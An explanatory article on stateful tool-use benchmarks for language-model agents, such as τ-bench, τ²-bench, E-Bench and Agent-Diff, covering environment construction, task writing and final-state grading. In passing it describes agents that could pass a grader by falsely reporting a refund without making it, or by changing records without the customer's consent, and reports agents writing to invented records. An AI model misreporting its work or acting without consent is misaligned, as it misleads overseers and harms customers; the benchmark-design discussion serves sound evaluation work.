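# Benchmarks for language-model agents that use tools over stateful databases: what they measure and how they saturate

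## What these benchmarks are, shown through one task

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model receives a request, calls software functions (its tools) to look up or change information, reads the results, and continues until the job is finished. Much of the work that companies want from such agents is clerical, such as refunds, rebookings and changes of address, which alter a few rows of a database and leave the rest unchanged. A stateful tool-use benchmark tests an agent on this kind of work. It consists of one or more simulated businesses, a list of requests for each, and a program that scores the agent mainly on the state of the database when it finishes. "Stateful" means that one tool call can change what the next one finds. For example, a refund call made after a cancellation finds the order already cancelled.

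One of the most widely used benchmarks is τ-bench, short for "tool-agent-user". Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, made it in 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated businesses, an online shop and an airline, each called a domain. The more general term is environment, which means a database, the tools that read and change it, and usually a set of written rules.

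### A return, two exchanges and one order

The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. Order #W2890441 belongs to a fictional customer, Mei Davis, and includes a blue stainless-steel water bottle that cost $54.04.

A second language model, the simulated user, plays Mei. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 for this role and gave it an instruction a few lines long. In the instruction, Mei Davis, in zip code 80217, wants to return the water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model should mention both requests together. If the shop can grant only one, Mei prefers "whatever saves you most money", but wants to know the saving either way. The instruction ends with "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

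The agent has none of this at the start. It has a policy, which in these benchmarks means the written rules of the business (in reinforcement learning, it means an agent's way of choosing actions). Under the retail policy, the agent must first identify the customer by e-mail address, or by name and zip code. Before changing the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may exchange an item only for another available version of the same product.

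The agent also has 15 tools. Six read the database, such as `get_order_details` and `get_product_details`. Seven write to it, including the two that matter for this task, `return_delivered_order_items` and `exchange_delivered_order_items`. The other two are a calculator and one that transfers the user to a human.

Mei cannot both return and exchange items from the same order, because the shop accepts either request only while the order's status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested", and an exchange changes it to "exchange requested". No tool in the suite reverses the change, so if the agent's first write is wrong, it fails the task.

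The transcript of another retail task shows an agent running into this problem. A customer, Yusuf Rossi, wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. OpenAI's gpt-4o exchanged the keyboard as soon as Yusuf agreed to it, then tried to exchange the thermostat and got the error "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". It transferred the case to a human with a note that the order had been delivered. The policy required it to collect all the items into one list before making the call.

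A competent agent would handle Mei roughly like this. It asks who is writing and looks up the name and zip code, which gives the user ID `mei_davis_8935`. It reads Mei's profile for the orders and payment methods, and the order for the items, prices and status. Then it reads two product listings, one for pet beds and one for office chairs, because the cheapest version also has to be in stock. The two exchanges together would save $41.64. Returning the bottle brings back its full price, $54.04, so the return wins by $12.40. The agent tells Mei both figures, explains that the order allows only one of the two changes, waits for a yes, and makes a single write:

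```
return_delivered_order_items(
    order_id="#W2890441",
    item_ids=["2366567022"],
    payment_method_id="credit_card_1061405")
```

Before that call, the agent only reads and talks, which it may do in any order and wording, within a limit of 30 actions. An episode (one attempt at one task) normally ends when the simulated user sends a stop marker. The evaluation software then checks the episode against an answer key. For this task, the key consists of the write above, which determines the goal state (the correct final database contents), and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", which must appear in the agent's messages. The episode scores 1 if the database and the messages both match, and 0 otherwise.

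All of this depends on there being one right outcome, and Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions to ensure that there is. Most of the odd details in Mei's instruction seem to serve that purpose. The preference for the larger saving determines which of two permitted changes Mei will accept. Mentioning both wishes together lets the agent notice the conflict before it changes anything. The instruction may still allow more than one outcome, because it names no payment method and the policy allows a refund either to the original method or to an existing gift card. The credit card in the answer key is the single correct choice only if Mei's profile contains no gift card.

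### What the agent cannot see

In the episode, the rules are in the agent's prompt, Mei's wishes are in the simulated user's prompt, and the prices are in the database. If all these facts were on one page, Mei's request would require only subtraction.

| Part of the task | Can the agent see it? | Can the simulated user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and tool descriptions | Yes | No |
| User instruction | No, only what the user reveals | Yes |
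| Database | Only through tool calls | No |
| Tool calls and their results | Yes | No |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Answer key | No | No |

So the agent has to ask the right questions as well as make the right tool calls. The simulated user also relies on what the agent reports. If the agent misreads a listing and quotes the wrong saving, Mei will choose based on that figure, and the final database may not match the goal state.

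Yao and colleagues write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. That is the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts step by step and never sees the full situation, only observations of it. The model has six components: states S, actions A, observations O, a transition function T, a reward function R and a space of instructions U. The first three each have a database part and a user part:

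```
S = S_db ⊗ S_user
A = A_db ∪ A_user
O = O_db ∪ O_user
```

The first line uses a product because each state pairs the current contents of the database, s_db, with the current state of the user, s_user, which is the instruction plus the conversation so far. The other two lines use a union because each action is either a tool call or a message to Mei, and each observation is either a tool's output or Mei's reply.

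The transition function, T: S × A → S × O, takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state and what the agent observes. For the database, it is deterministic Python code. A call to `get_order_details` returns the order and leaves s_db unchanged. A call to `exchange_delivered_order_items` either changes the order's status and returns the updated record, or returns an error and changes nothing. For the user, the transition is random because the software adds the agent's message to the conversation and samples a reply from the language model. Two runs of Mei's task can therefore unfold differently even though they start from the same records and instruction. This is why Yao and colleagues repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

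The reward R depends only on the state. The conversation is part of s_user, so the final state contains the agent's messages as well as the final database. The reward can therefore depend on what the agent told Mei, which is half of the test.

### Checking the call, the answer or the records

A simpler way to test tool use is to check only the model's function call. The tester gives the model a request and a list of functions, then checks whether its call has a valid function name and arguments of the right type, or whether it matches a reference call. Yao and colleagues cite the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, ToolBench and MetaTool as benchmarks of function calling. They object that the opening instruction in such benchmarks already contains everything the model needs, so the model has no user to question.

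Checking that a tool call is well formed is a weak test in a case like Mei's. Suppose the agent calls the exchange tool with the right order number, the pet bed and the chair, two cheaper in-stock replacements, and Mei's own card. The call is well formed and the shop's software would carry it out, but it is wrong because it leaves Mei $12.40 worse off than the return would and makes the return impossible.

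OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, publishes its own runs of a later version of the airline tasks on its *τ²-Bench* page. In one run, a small Llama model had to deal with a customer who wanted to remove a passenger from a booking. The model began with a write to a reservation number the customer had never given, for a passenger called "John Doe" who isn't in the data. The arguments were well-formed and fitted the tool's schema. OpenRouter notes that a small model can therefore look fine on schema-level metrics and still fail the task.

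Checking only the final answer has the opposite weakness. An agent could pass by telling Mei that the return has gone through and quoting $54.04 and $41.64 correctly, without ever calling the return tool or changing the order.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used record inspection before τ-bench did. It tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a card game and a MySQL database. In the database environment, the agent writes its own SQL commands. Some tasks are questions, such as how many medals the United States won according to a table of Olympic results, and the software compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Other tasks require inserting or updating rows. For these, the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of the resulting table and compares it with the hash of the correctly modified table. This is an early form of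 final-state grading, applied to one table at a time.

Liu and colleagues also described their tasks as a POMDP. Their agent received the whole request at the start, but the state of the machine was hidden, so the agent had to query a table to learn what was in it. τ-bench also hid the request, which a customer revealed piece by piece, and added a policy that could require the agent to refuse it.

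Two other benchmarks, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, date from about the same time. ToolSandbox also pairs the agent with a simulated user, but its tools cover more domains. The comparison table in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later customer-service benchmark, lists 34 tools over eleven domains and conversations of roughly 10 to 30 turns for ToolSandbox, and 28 tools over two domains and 30 to 50 turns for τ-bench. In AppWorld, the agent has no customer to question and instead writes code that operates simulated everyday apps, such as e-mail and payments. Unit tests then inspect the apps' databases.

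### The size of τ-bench and its first results

τ-bench is small: 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues chose a small set of carefully checked tasks, run several times each, over a large one.

The airline environment has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. Its policy is harder to follow than the shop's. The number of free checked bags, for example, depends on both the customer's membership tier and the cabin. The airline's tools also enforce less of the policy. The shop's tools return an error if the agent tries a second exchange on the same order, but the airline's tools allow cancellations that the policy forbids, so the agent has to check the policy itself before cancelling.

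In the 2024 experiments, gpt-4o ranked first among twelve models and solved 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks on average over repeated attempts. The older gpt-3.5-turbo solved 20.0% and 10.8%. Yao and colleagues read 36 retail episodes in which gpt-4o was at fault. In about 55% of them, it had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or missing information. In a quarter, it made the same kind of wrong decision as in Yusuf's transcript, and in the remaining fifth or so, it handled only part of a compound request.

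τ-bench also tested the agents with the policy deleted from the prompt. Without it, gpt-4o's score fell by 4.4 percentage points on retail and 22.4 on airline. Retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent could get most of its retail score without using the policy. A good retail result in 2024 was therefore poor evidence that a model could follow unfamiliar rules, and the airline result was better evidence.

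These scores are now out of date. On the same 50 airline tasks, the best result on the *Benchmark* page of HAL, Princeton's leaderboard for agents, is 58.8%. In November 2026 the leading model on OpenRouter reached 80.0%, though with corrected versions of the tasks and a different simulated user. Sierra, which built τ-bench to find out whether a model could be a reliable customer-service agent, calls that ability "table stakes now" in its *Hyper-𝜏-bench* announcement.

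## Building the environments and the tasks

Before an agent could attempt Mei Davis's return, Sierra had to make a database schema (the tables and their columns), the records that fill it, the tools, the policy, and the task with its answer key. It also needed some evidence that the task had one right outcome. Most builders work in about this order, and early decisions limit later ones. For example, nobody can write a warranty task if no table stores warranties.

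### Schema and data

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues aimed for the simplest schemas that still resembled a shop and an airline. Simple records are easier to keep consistent, and an annotator can work out the right outcome by hand. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large companies, built a benchmark of office and support work with a more complex database. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes 164 tables, against three in τ-bench by the paper's count. The paper also reports 1.7 foreign keys per table, against 0.7 in τ-bench. A foreign key is a column whose values must match a row in another table, as the user ID in an order must match a user.

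When tables have more links between them, an agent has to do more lookups before it can make a valid write. Malay and colleagues read failed runs and found agents creating records without first looking up the ones they had to reference. In one task, the agent had to create an HR topic under a particular category, but it never retrieved the list of categories and inserted an orphaned topic. Dense links also make more work for the builder, who has to fill them all correctly and check more tables for unwanted changes.

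Yao and colleagues produced the records by writing an example entry, having GPT-4 write code that samples more entries like it, and fixing the minor bugs by hand. Such code can generate any number of rows with little effort, but the rows contain only the patterns programmed into it. ServiceNow instead had more than 160 contributors, recruited through the annotation firm Turing, build the environments and tasks. Annotators added tables and records as each task required.

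An environment that grows around its tasks may contain little besides the objects those tasks need. An agent may then find a record whose dependencies are missing, or pick the right record only because there are few wrong ones. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, is designed to avoid these problems.

Builders must also decide how messy the data should be. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) simulates one company and includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and search results that stop at a page limit without warning, all of which occur in real company data. The builder still has to know the right answer, so each planted contradiction needs a rule for which record to treat as correct.

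### Tools and policy

Each business rule can be enforced in the tools' code or only stated in the written policy. τ-bench enforces more of the rules in code in its retail domain than in its airline domain. When the code enforces a rule, an agent that tries to break it usually gets an error message it can read and recover from, instead of making a lasting mistake. This makes the environment safer but a weaker test of whether the agent follows the policy.

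Final-state grading can check a rule that exists only in the policy if breaking the rule leaves a trace in the records. One EnterpriseOps-Gym task has the agent attach a help article to a support case. The policy requires the agent to label the article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it solved the case, and "applied" otherwise. In the example run, the agent found the article by search and entered "resolution", so a query on that column catches the violation. τ-bench requires the agent to get an explicit yes, but no column records whether it did. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can return an item without asking and still score 1.

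The number of tools in a benchmark can be a weak guide to its difficulty. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 512 tools, but in the main experiments each agent received only the tools that its task required. When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 5, 10 or 15 plausible but unnecessary tools, its success rate rose by at most 2.35 percentage points. They concluded that choosing among tools was not what limited the agents' performance.

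Sierra wrote τ-bench's policies by hand before writing the tasks. For the telecom company in its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), language models drafted the policy from finished tasks and solutions, and people then edited it. A policy written this way covers every task, but it probably contains fewer irrelevant rules than one written before the tasks, and real manuals contain many such rules. A second version of the telecom policy, which spelled out the workflow for each kind of problem, slightly raised scores in the normal setting but lowered them when the agent already had the list of correct tool calls.

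### Writing tasks by hand

Yao and colleagues used trial and error to write instructions that, like Mei's, are meant to allow only one outcome. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent based on gpt-4-turbo on the task, read the transcript for anything the simulated user had been free to decide, and tightened the wording. They repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. They also used the agent's tool calls as a draft of the answer key, since correcting a list of calls is quicker than writing one. Finally, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task with a low or zero success rate.

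These runs reveal tasks whose defects make agents fail. They are less likely to reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, because nobody looks closely at a task with a high success rate.

The method is slow. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of its 127 tasks, set in five real applications, took three to five hours of expert work, even with help from language-model agents. An expert and an agent explore the application together, the agent proposes a task and drafts a checking script, and the expert carries out the task and corrects the script. They then make the task harder and repeat the process. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports four to six hours to implement each of Toolathlon's 108 tasks, and about five more for each round of checking. With one round of checking per task, the whole set would take roughly 1,000 to 1,200 hours.

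What the hours buy is variety. A person can think up a customer like Mei, and the next task need not resemble hers.

### Composing tasks from small faults

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk to the agent. In the telecom environment of τ²-bench, the customer also has a faulty phone that only they can operate. The agent can look up the account or enable roaming on the line, while the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the customer has 30 tools for a second database that represents the phone.

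The POMDP from τ-bench therefore becomes a decentralised one (a Dec-POMDP), in which two players act on one world and each sees only part of it:

```
S       = S_world ⊗ S_history
S_world = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user
```

The world state pairs the company's records with the state of the phone, and the history holds all messages and tool calls. The agent and the user each have their own actions and observations. There is still a single reward, which depends on whether the phone works at the end.

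The phone also makes the simulated user more reliable. A user model with only written instructions may invent a detail or contradict itself, but one with a status-bar tool can check what the phone shows. Human reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. The samples were small, with only 50 conversations in telecom.

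Dual control also lets a builder measure the ability to solve a problem separately from the ability to guide a user through the solution. Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in a second mode, where the agent received a written ticket and had all the tools, including the phone's. When the agent had to guide a user instead, the score of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 fell by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini by 25. The faults and repairs were the same in both modes, so the drop came from having to work through the user.

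The telecom tasks come from a program. Its building block is a single fault with three kinds of function attached:

- initialization functions create the fault, for example `set_airplane_mode(True)`
- solution functions repair it with tools that the agent or the user has, for example `toggle_airplane_mode()`
- assertion functions test the result, for example `assert_service_status("connected")`

Faults that exclude each other, or are alternatives, belong to the same group. The program makes a task by taking at most one fault from each group and joining their functions. Groups of n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on faults give (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₃ + 1)… − 1 possible combinations, excluding the selection with no faults. Fifteen groups, covering three kinds of complaint, gave 2,285 tasks. Barres and colleagues sampled 114 of them, with between two and nine faults each.

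The program can also check each task by running the initialization functions, then the solutions, and confirming that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last solution has run, so an agent cannot pass by repairing only some of the faults. Designers can make a task harder by adding faults, because each one requires more diagnosis and more steps.

The τ²-bench generator saved people from writing the 2,285 combinations by hand, but they still had to design the faults, the mock phone and the tools. Sierra's announcement presents the generator as an end to laborious scenario writing, while Barres and colleagues say that new domains depend heavily on human experts. The tasks are much alike, since each involves a phone with several faults. The company's records hold only four customers, nine lines and five plans, so there is little to search for.

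### Synthesising the environment and the tasks

E-Bench, which Tencent published in July 2026, uses models to build nearly everything. It simulates three of the company's products: the mobile game Honor of Kings, the streaming service QQ Music and the video-call service Tencent Meeting. Zheng and colleagues build each environment once and generate about a hundred tasks from it.

Construction starts from a schema, which gives a graph of which tables refer to which. In QQ Music, songs refer to albums and albums to artists, while each playlist entry refers to both a playlist and a song. A language model then fills the tables in an order that follows these foreign keys, so that artists exist before the albums that refer to them. When it fills a dependent table, the model receives the parent record and must query the database for existing candidates. It can add rows only through an insertion tool,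 and the database rejects any row with a missing reference or a duplicate key.

This prevents records from referring to rows that don't exist, but their values can still be inconsistent. For example, a meeting can refer to an existing room and existing employees but end before it starts. Zheng and colleagues therefore run repair scripts that compare fields and tables and correct impossible dates, wrong totals and mismatched statuses. They then build and test tools that use the database, such as tools for searching for a song or booking a room. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

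The task writer, Claude Opus 4.7, has more access than the agents being tested. It works on a temporary copy of the database, can query every table directly in SQL, and can run programs that call the tools in loops. For a given user, it inspects the data, chooses which records to change, changes them, and then writes the request that would have led to those changes. A rewriting step then removes anything that only someone with SQL access would know. This step keeps values that a user would naturally give, such as a playlist name, but replaces a list of song IDs with the rule that produced it, such as "add the unavailable songs in my favorites".

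The software compares the database before and after the task writer's changes and stores the state diff, a list of the rows inserted, changed or deleted, as the answer key. Candidate tasks that changed nothing or took too many tool calls are dropped at this stage.

Three validators (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and, again, Claude Opus 4.7) then attempt each remaining task with the same SQL and code access. Zheng and colleagues keep a task if at least two validators reproduce the recorded diff. They also discard tasks that a weak model solves easily, and balance the rest across six types of skill, such as combining several filter conditions or judging an exact threshold.

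| Environment | Tables | Rows | Tasks | Row changes per task (mean) | Agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor of Kings | 16 | 18,646 | 110 | 3 to 25 (9.5) | 33 |
| QQ Music | 12 | 28,321 | 104 | 5 to 80 (16.5) | 27 |
| Tencent Meeting | 13 | 29,350 | 109 | 7 to 221 (48.5) | 25 |
| Total | 41 | 76,317 | 323 | 3 to 221 (24.9) | |

The agent under test gets the request and the product's ordinary tools, but not SQL. In one Honor of Kings task, a player wants to tidy a friend list. The agent must find the friends who have played with the player in the last 30 days, have a joint win rate of at least 50% and have no special relationship yet. It must star the one with the highest intimacy score and make that friend a "best buddy". It must then delete every friend who has not played with the player in those 30 days, has an intimacy score below 200 and has no special relationship. This would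 take a few SQL queries, but one model made 46 calls with the game's own tools and still failed, because it had first set the star in the wrong direction and never removed it.

Synthesis on this scale takes little labour per task, and a builder can produce new tasks whenever old ones leak or become too easy. I would give the two-in-three vote less weight than a vote among three independent validators, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks and is also one of the validators, so a task can pass with its vote and one other. All three validators have SQL access, so their agreement shows that the diff follows from the request, but not that an agent can find everything it needs through the product's tools. The best model solved nearly 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so most are certainly possible. Tencent has released neither the environments nor the tasks, which protects them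 from leaking but prevents outsiders from checking the remaining tasks.

Models also tend to write tasks that are easy for models. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes an Amazon system that generates environments for training agents. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times and counted a task as easy if its average score was at least 0.8. By that standard, 66% of 300 tasks written by human experts were easy, compared with 90% of 217 tasks from an earlier synthetic generator. AutoGym specifies the solution, the checks and the misleading records before building an environment around them. In its harder setting, 51% of the tasks were easy. Of its 350 candidates, 280 remained after repair.

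### Checking a task before release

The most basic check is to run a reference solution on a fresh copy of the environment. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) did this for all 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce benchmark of customer-service and sales work. A pass shows that the task is possible and that the checker accepts at least one right outcome, but a checker that accepts everything would also pass. To test for this problem in MCPMark, Wu and colleagues had experts alter the final state by hand to see whether the script detected the failure.

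Neither check can show that the request has only one reasonable reading. That takes several attempts by people or models that do not know the answer, which is the purpose of τ-bench's 40 trial runs and E-Bench's three validators. Models are cheap to run but may share a misreading, and having people attempt the tasks takes hours. A builder with a limited budget could have people attempt the tasks where models disagree, plus a random sample of those where the models agree.

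Builders can also repair too much. If they rewrite every task that agents fail, the benchmark shifts towards tasks those agents can already do. Noronha and colleagues therefore repair a task only if it has a defect, such as a missing record, and leave sound tasks unchanged even when agents fail them.

### Simulated businesses and real applications

The shop, the airline, the telecom company and Tencent's products are simulations. They are quick to copy, identical for every agent and safe to damage, but they behave only in ways their builders imagined. *World of Workflows* (2026) uses a real ServiceNow developer instance, which has side effects that few builders of a simulation would think to include. One update can set off automatic workflows that change other records, and the tool's reply may not mention those changes.

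Toolathlon goes furthest towards real software, with 32 applications and 604 tools. Li and colleagues wanted realistic starting points, such as a course with dozens of students or a full inbox. To fill a real Gmail inbox with mail from hundreds of senders, everyone who runs the benchmark would need hundreds of Google accounts and would have to reset the inbox before every run. The team used remote services such as Notion and Google Calendar where they could, and elsewhere installed open-source equivalents in containers (isolated packages of software that start from the same state each time). Poste.io replaces Gmail, and WooCommerce replaces Shopify. A script or a folder of prepared files sets up the starting state for 72 of the 108 tasks. Many of the public MCP servers had bugs or lacked necessary tools, so the team repaired or extended them.

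The correct answers to some Toolathlon tasks change over time. One task depends on Nvidia's current shareholders, so the checking script looks them up during grading. This keeps the task valid for years, but agents tested in different months face different data.

Scale AI's MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. The agent sees 6 to 37 tools per task and needs only 2 to 8. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, fix the version of each server and restart it between runs. However, many servers pass requests to live services, which return rate limits and temporary errors as in ordinary use, and whose data can change. Bandi and colleagues list these data changes among the limits of their results. A language model grades the agent's final answer against a list of about five factual claims per task, without inspecting the database records. MCP-Atlas therefore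 tests finding and combining information, and a high score is weak evidence that an agent changes databases correctly.

In MCPMark, Notion and GitHub run remotely, while a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a browser run locally. MCPMark resets the environment after each run. In 2025 the best model, a version of GPT-5, solved 76% of the PostgreSQL tasks but 42% of the Notion tasks and 48% of the GitHub ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that models do better on local software because developers can easily simulate it to produce training data, while records of real use of remote services are expensive to collect. The Notion and GitHub tasks may also be harder, and nobody ran them on a local copy to check.

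| Benchmark | Tasks | Software behind the tools | Starting state | What the grader examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 165 | Simulated | Same database for each run of a task | Records and messages |
| E-Bench | 323 | Simulated | Fresh copy of the product's database | Row changes |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 1,150 | Simulated, in containers | Shared data plus additions for the task | Records, through SQL |
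| CRM-Agent-Bench | 555 | Simulated | Fresh reset, with optional changes for the task | Calls, replies and records |
| MCPMark | 127 | Real, local and remote | One of 38 prepared states | Final state, through a script |
| Toolathlon | 108 | Real, local and remote | Script or files for 72 tasks | Final state, through a script |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | Real, many services live | Restarted servers, changing data | Final answer |

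A simulation or a local container is better for comparing agents over a year or more, because the builder can restore it exactly. Real remote services are worth the effort when the goal is to test whether an agent can handle the faults and unexpected behavior of those particular services.

### Two enterprise environments

The 1,150 tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym cover customer service, HR, IT support, e-mail, calendar, team chat and file storage, and one group of tasks combines several of these. Its large environments are harder to copy than two of its smaller features.

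One set of 30 tasks is impossible to complete because a tool is missing, the policy forbids the request, or a resource is unavailable, such as an inactive user. The agent should stop and leave the system unchanged, and about ten checks per task test for side effects. GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting did best, with 53.9%, although it averaged only 21.9% over the whole benchmark. An agent that never wrote to the database would presumably pass all of these tasks, so the result means little without the score on ordinary tasks.

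The other feature is a written plan for each task, in which the expert who carries out the task explains each step and the rule behind it. Malay and colleagues later gave these plans to agents as a diagnostic. On customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16.7% to 55.7%, and three weaker models gained between 14 and 35 points across the three domains they attempted. The agents could make the calls once they knew which ones were needed. These figures are from early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 led with 37.4%. The newer Claude Fable 5 ranks first in an independent implementation, reported on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page.

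CRM-Agent-Bench (October 2026) gives each task a contract, which is a list of checks that must all pass. Some checks require a particular result, such as a tool call, a value in the agent's reply or a balance in the final records. Others prohibit actions, such as calling a certain tool, using another customer's ID or changing certain records. In one run the agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and the order of its calls passed, but the contract failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

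Banerjee and colleagues also check that the agent can call each forbidden tool, because banning a tool it cannot call tests nothing. Prohibitions also need to be paired with a requirement, because an agent can obey them without doing the job. On tasks with prohibitions, agents respected them in 91.2% of trials but fulfilled the whole contract in only 66.8%. Under such a detailed contract, however, an agent can reach the right records and still fail because it did not make a required call or follow a required order.

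### What more environments add

A benchmark needs several environments to distinguish an agent that follows rules well from one that happens to suit a particular environment. Grok-4.5 led on E-Bench's QQ Music tasks but was only average on Honor of Kings. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the overall leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had sole first place in only one of nine domains, retail, while the small open model Muse Glimmer 30B ranked twelfth overall and first in customer support. The customer support ranking is based on 125 tasks. The sales domain has only 18, so one task there is worth more than five points and the ranking is weak evidence of which agent is better.

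How much a new environment adds depends on what it changes. E-Bench's three products, a game, a music service and meeting software, have different tables and tools, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the tasks in the same way, to the same six skill types, and the same three models approved them. If Claude Opus 4.7 never writes a task in which the customer changes their mind halfway, that case is missing from all three environments.

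A benchmark with many tasks can still have little variety. Malay and colleagues looked up how many distinct templates earlier benchmarks used for their tasks. CRMArena, a Salesforce benchmark, has 1,170 tasks from 9 templates, or 130 tasks per template, and its successor CRMArena-Pro has 8,560 from 19. An agent that can do one task from a template can probably do most of the others, so the number of templates is a better guide to breadth than the number of tasks.

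Benchmarks can also add variety by connecting the parts of a single business. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, answering one customer question can involve orders, products, compatibility data, warranties and current promotions. EnterpriseOps-Gym's combined tasks similarly span separate office systems. The best model in the original experiments solved 30.7% of these combined tasks.

The telecom domain in Sierra's τ²-bench differs from the retail and airline domains in design as well as subject. The customer has tools, the tasks are built from faults, and the test is whether the phone works. gpt-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. A second retail domain with different products and the same kind of customer would probably not have exposed that weakness.

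## Grading the final database state

When Mei Davis's episode ends, the evaluation software has the shop's database, the conversation and the answer key, and must use them to decide whether the agent passed or failed. Benchmarks' grading methods differ mainly in how they treat changes that nobody asked for and how readily they accept a good outcome that the task's author did not foresee.

### Exact match

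τ-bench has the simplest rule. Yao and colleagues define the reward for an episode as a product:

```
r = r_action × r_output
```

The value of r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and 0 otherwise. The value of r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string, such as "54.04" and "41.64" in Mei's task. An agent scores 0 if it returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64, or if it quotes both figures but returns the wrong item.

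Since the whole database has to match, an episode also fails if the agent makes collateral changes, or changes the task did not call for. For example, the episode fails if the agent returns Mei's bottle correctly but also edits another customer's address.

τ²-bench has no single rule. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* page documents the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the benchmark and gives a separate rule for each domain. An airline task may require certain tool calls, certain information for the customer, and goals written in plain language, which a grading model judges. Telecom tasks combine tool calls with a check of the end state. For most tasks in banking, a newer domain, the software replays the required actions to build the goal state and compares the agent's database with it. For the rest, it only checks that the agent took the required actions. A pass therefore means something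 different in each domain, and an airline pass can depend partly on a model's opinion.

### Assertions over a state diff

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades the changes instead of the whole database. Its 224 tasks run on local replicas of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent writes shell commands that call the services' interfaces. The benchmark software redirects those calls to the replicas, copies every table before and after the episode, and computes the state diff, using each row's key to tell an updated row from a new one.

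The answer key is a list of assertions about this diff. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields, and the number of rows that should match. A condition can check for an exact value or only a substring, so the key for a task that asks for a Slack message can require the meeting date without requiring exact wording. The key also lists fields to ignore, such as timestamps.

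Pysklo and colleagues then add what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change in the diff must either fit an assertion or touch only ignored fields, and any other change counts as a side effect. Let A be a task's assertions, and let clean be 1 if the episode had no side effects and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports two results:

```
Pass  = clean × [1 if every assertion in A holds, otherwise 0]

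Score = Σ clean × (number of assertions in A that hold)
        ───────────────────────────────────────────────
              Σ (number of assertions in A)
```

The sums run over all tasks. The score gives partial credit for unfinished work, but a single side effect reduces a task's score to zero. The score and the pass rate can rank agents differently. Without documentation for the services, Gemini 3 Flash completed 67% of the tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast completed 52%, but Grok's score was slightly higher, at 74.9 against 73.8. The pass rate is more useful for work that nobody will check afterwards, because a half-finished refund still leaves the customer with a problem.

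Under the rule that Yao and colleagues published for τ-bench, any extra change makes the databases differ. This does not fit the claim by Pysklo and colleagues that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses unrelated changes. Agent-Diff is more flexible than an exact match because its key can ignore fields and allow different wording. It also makes failures easier to diagnose, since a failed assertion shows which requirement the agent missed.

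### Products of checks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft with a benchmark of 507 tasks. The tasks take place in five fictional organisations: an online retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. The grading rule is a product of checks, each worth 0 or 1:

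```
e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ)
V = c₁(s_T, e, ρ) × c₂(s_T, e, ρ) × … × c_m(s_T, e, ρ)
```

Here s₀ and s_T are the states at the start and end, ρ is the record of the episode, and e is the list of side effects that the software extracts from them. A task passes only if every check passes.

In practice, the main check is close to τ-bench's, although the formula allows almost any combination of conditions. The software compares a hash of the final database with the hash of one "golden" state, then lists the fields that differ. This comparison is the only test for 477 tasks. For the other 30, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final reply, such as whether it revealed a hotel's confidential classification, because the database would not record that disclosure.

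Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models in ThinkingBox. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one call of a kind that changes data and had closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response was also free of errors. A test that checked only for these signs would have accepted most of the failures. The database comparison found a wrong field value in 78% of the failed attempts, a missing change in 25% and an unintended extra change in 43%. These categories overlap, so an attempt with an extra change may also have had other errors.

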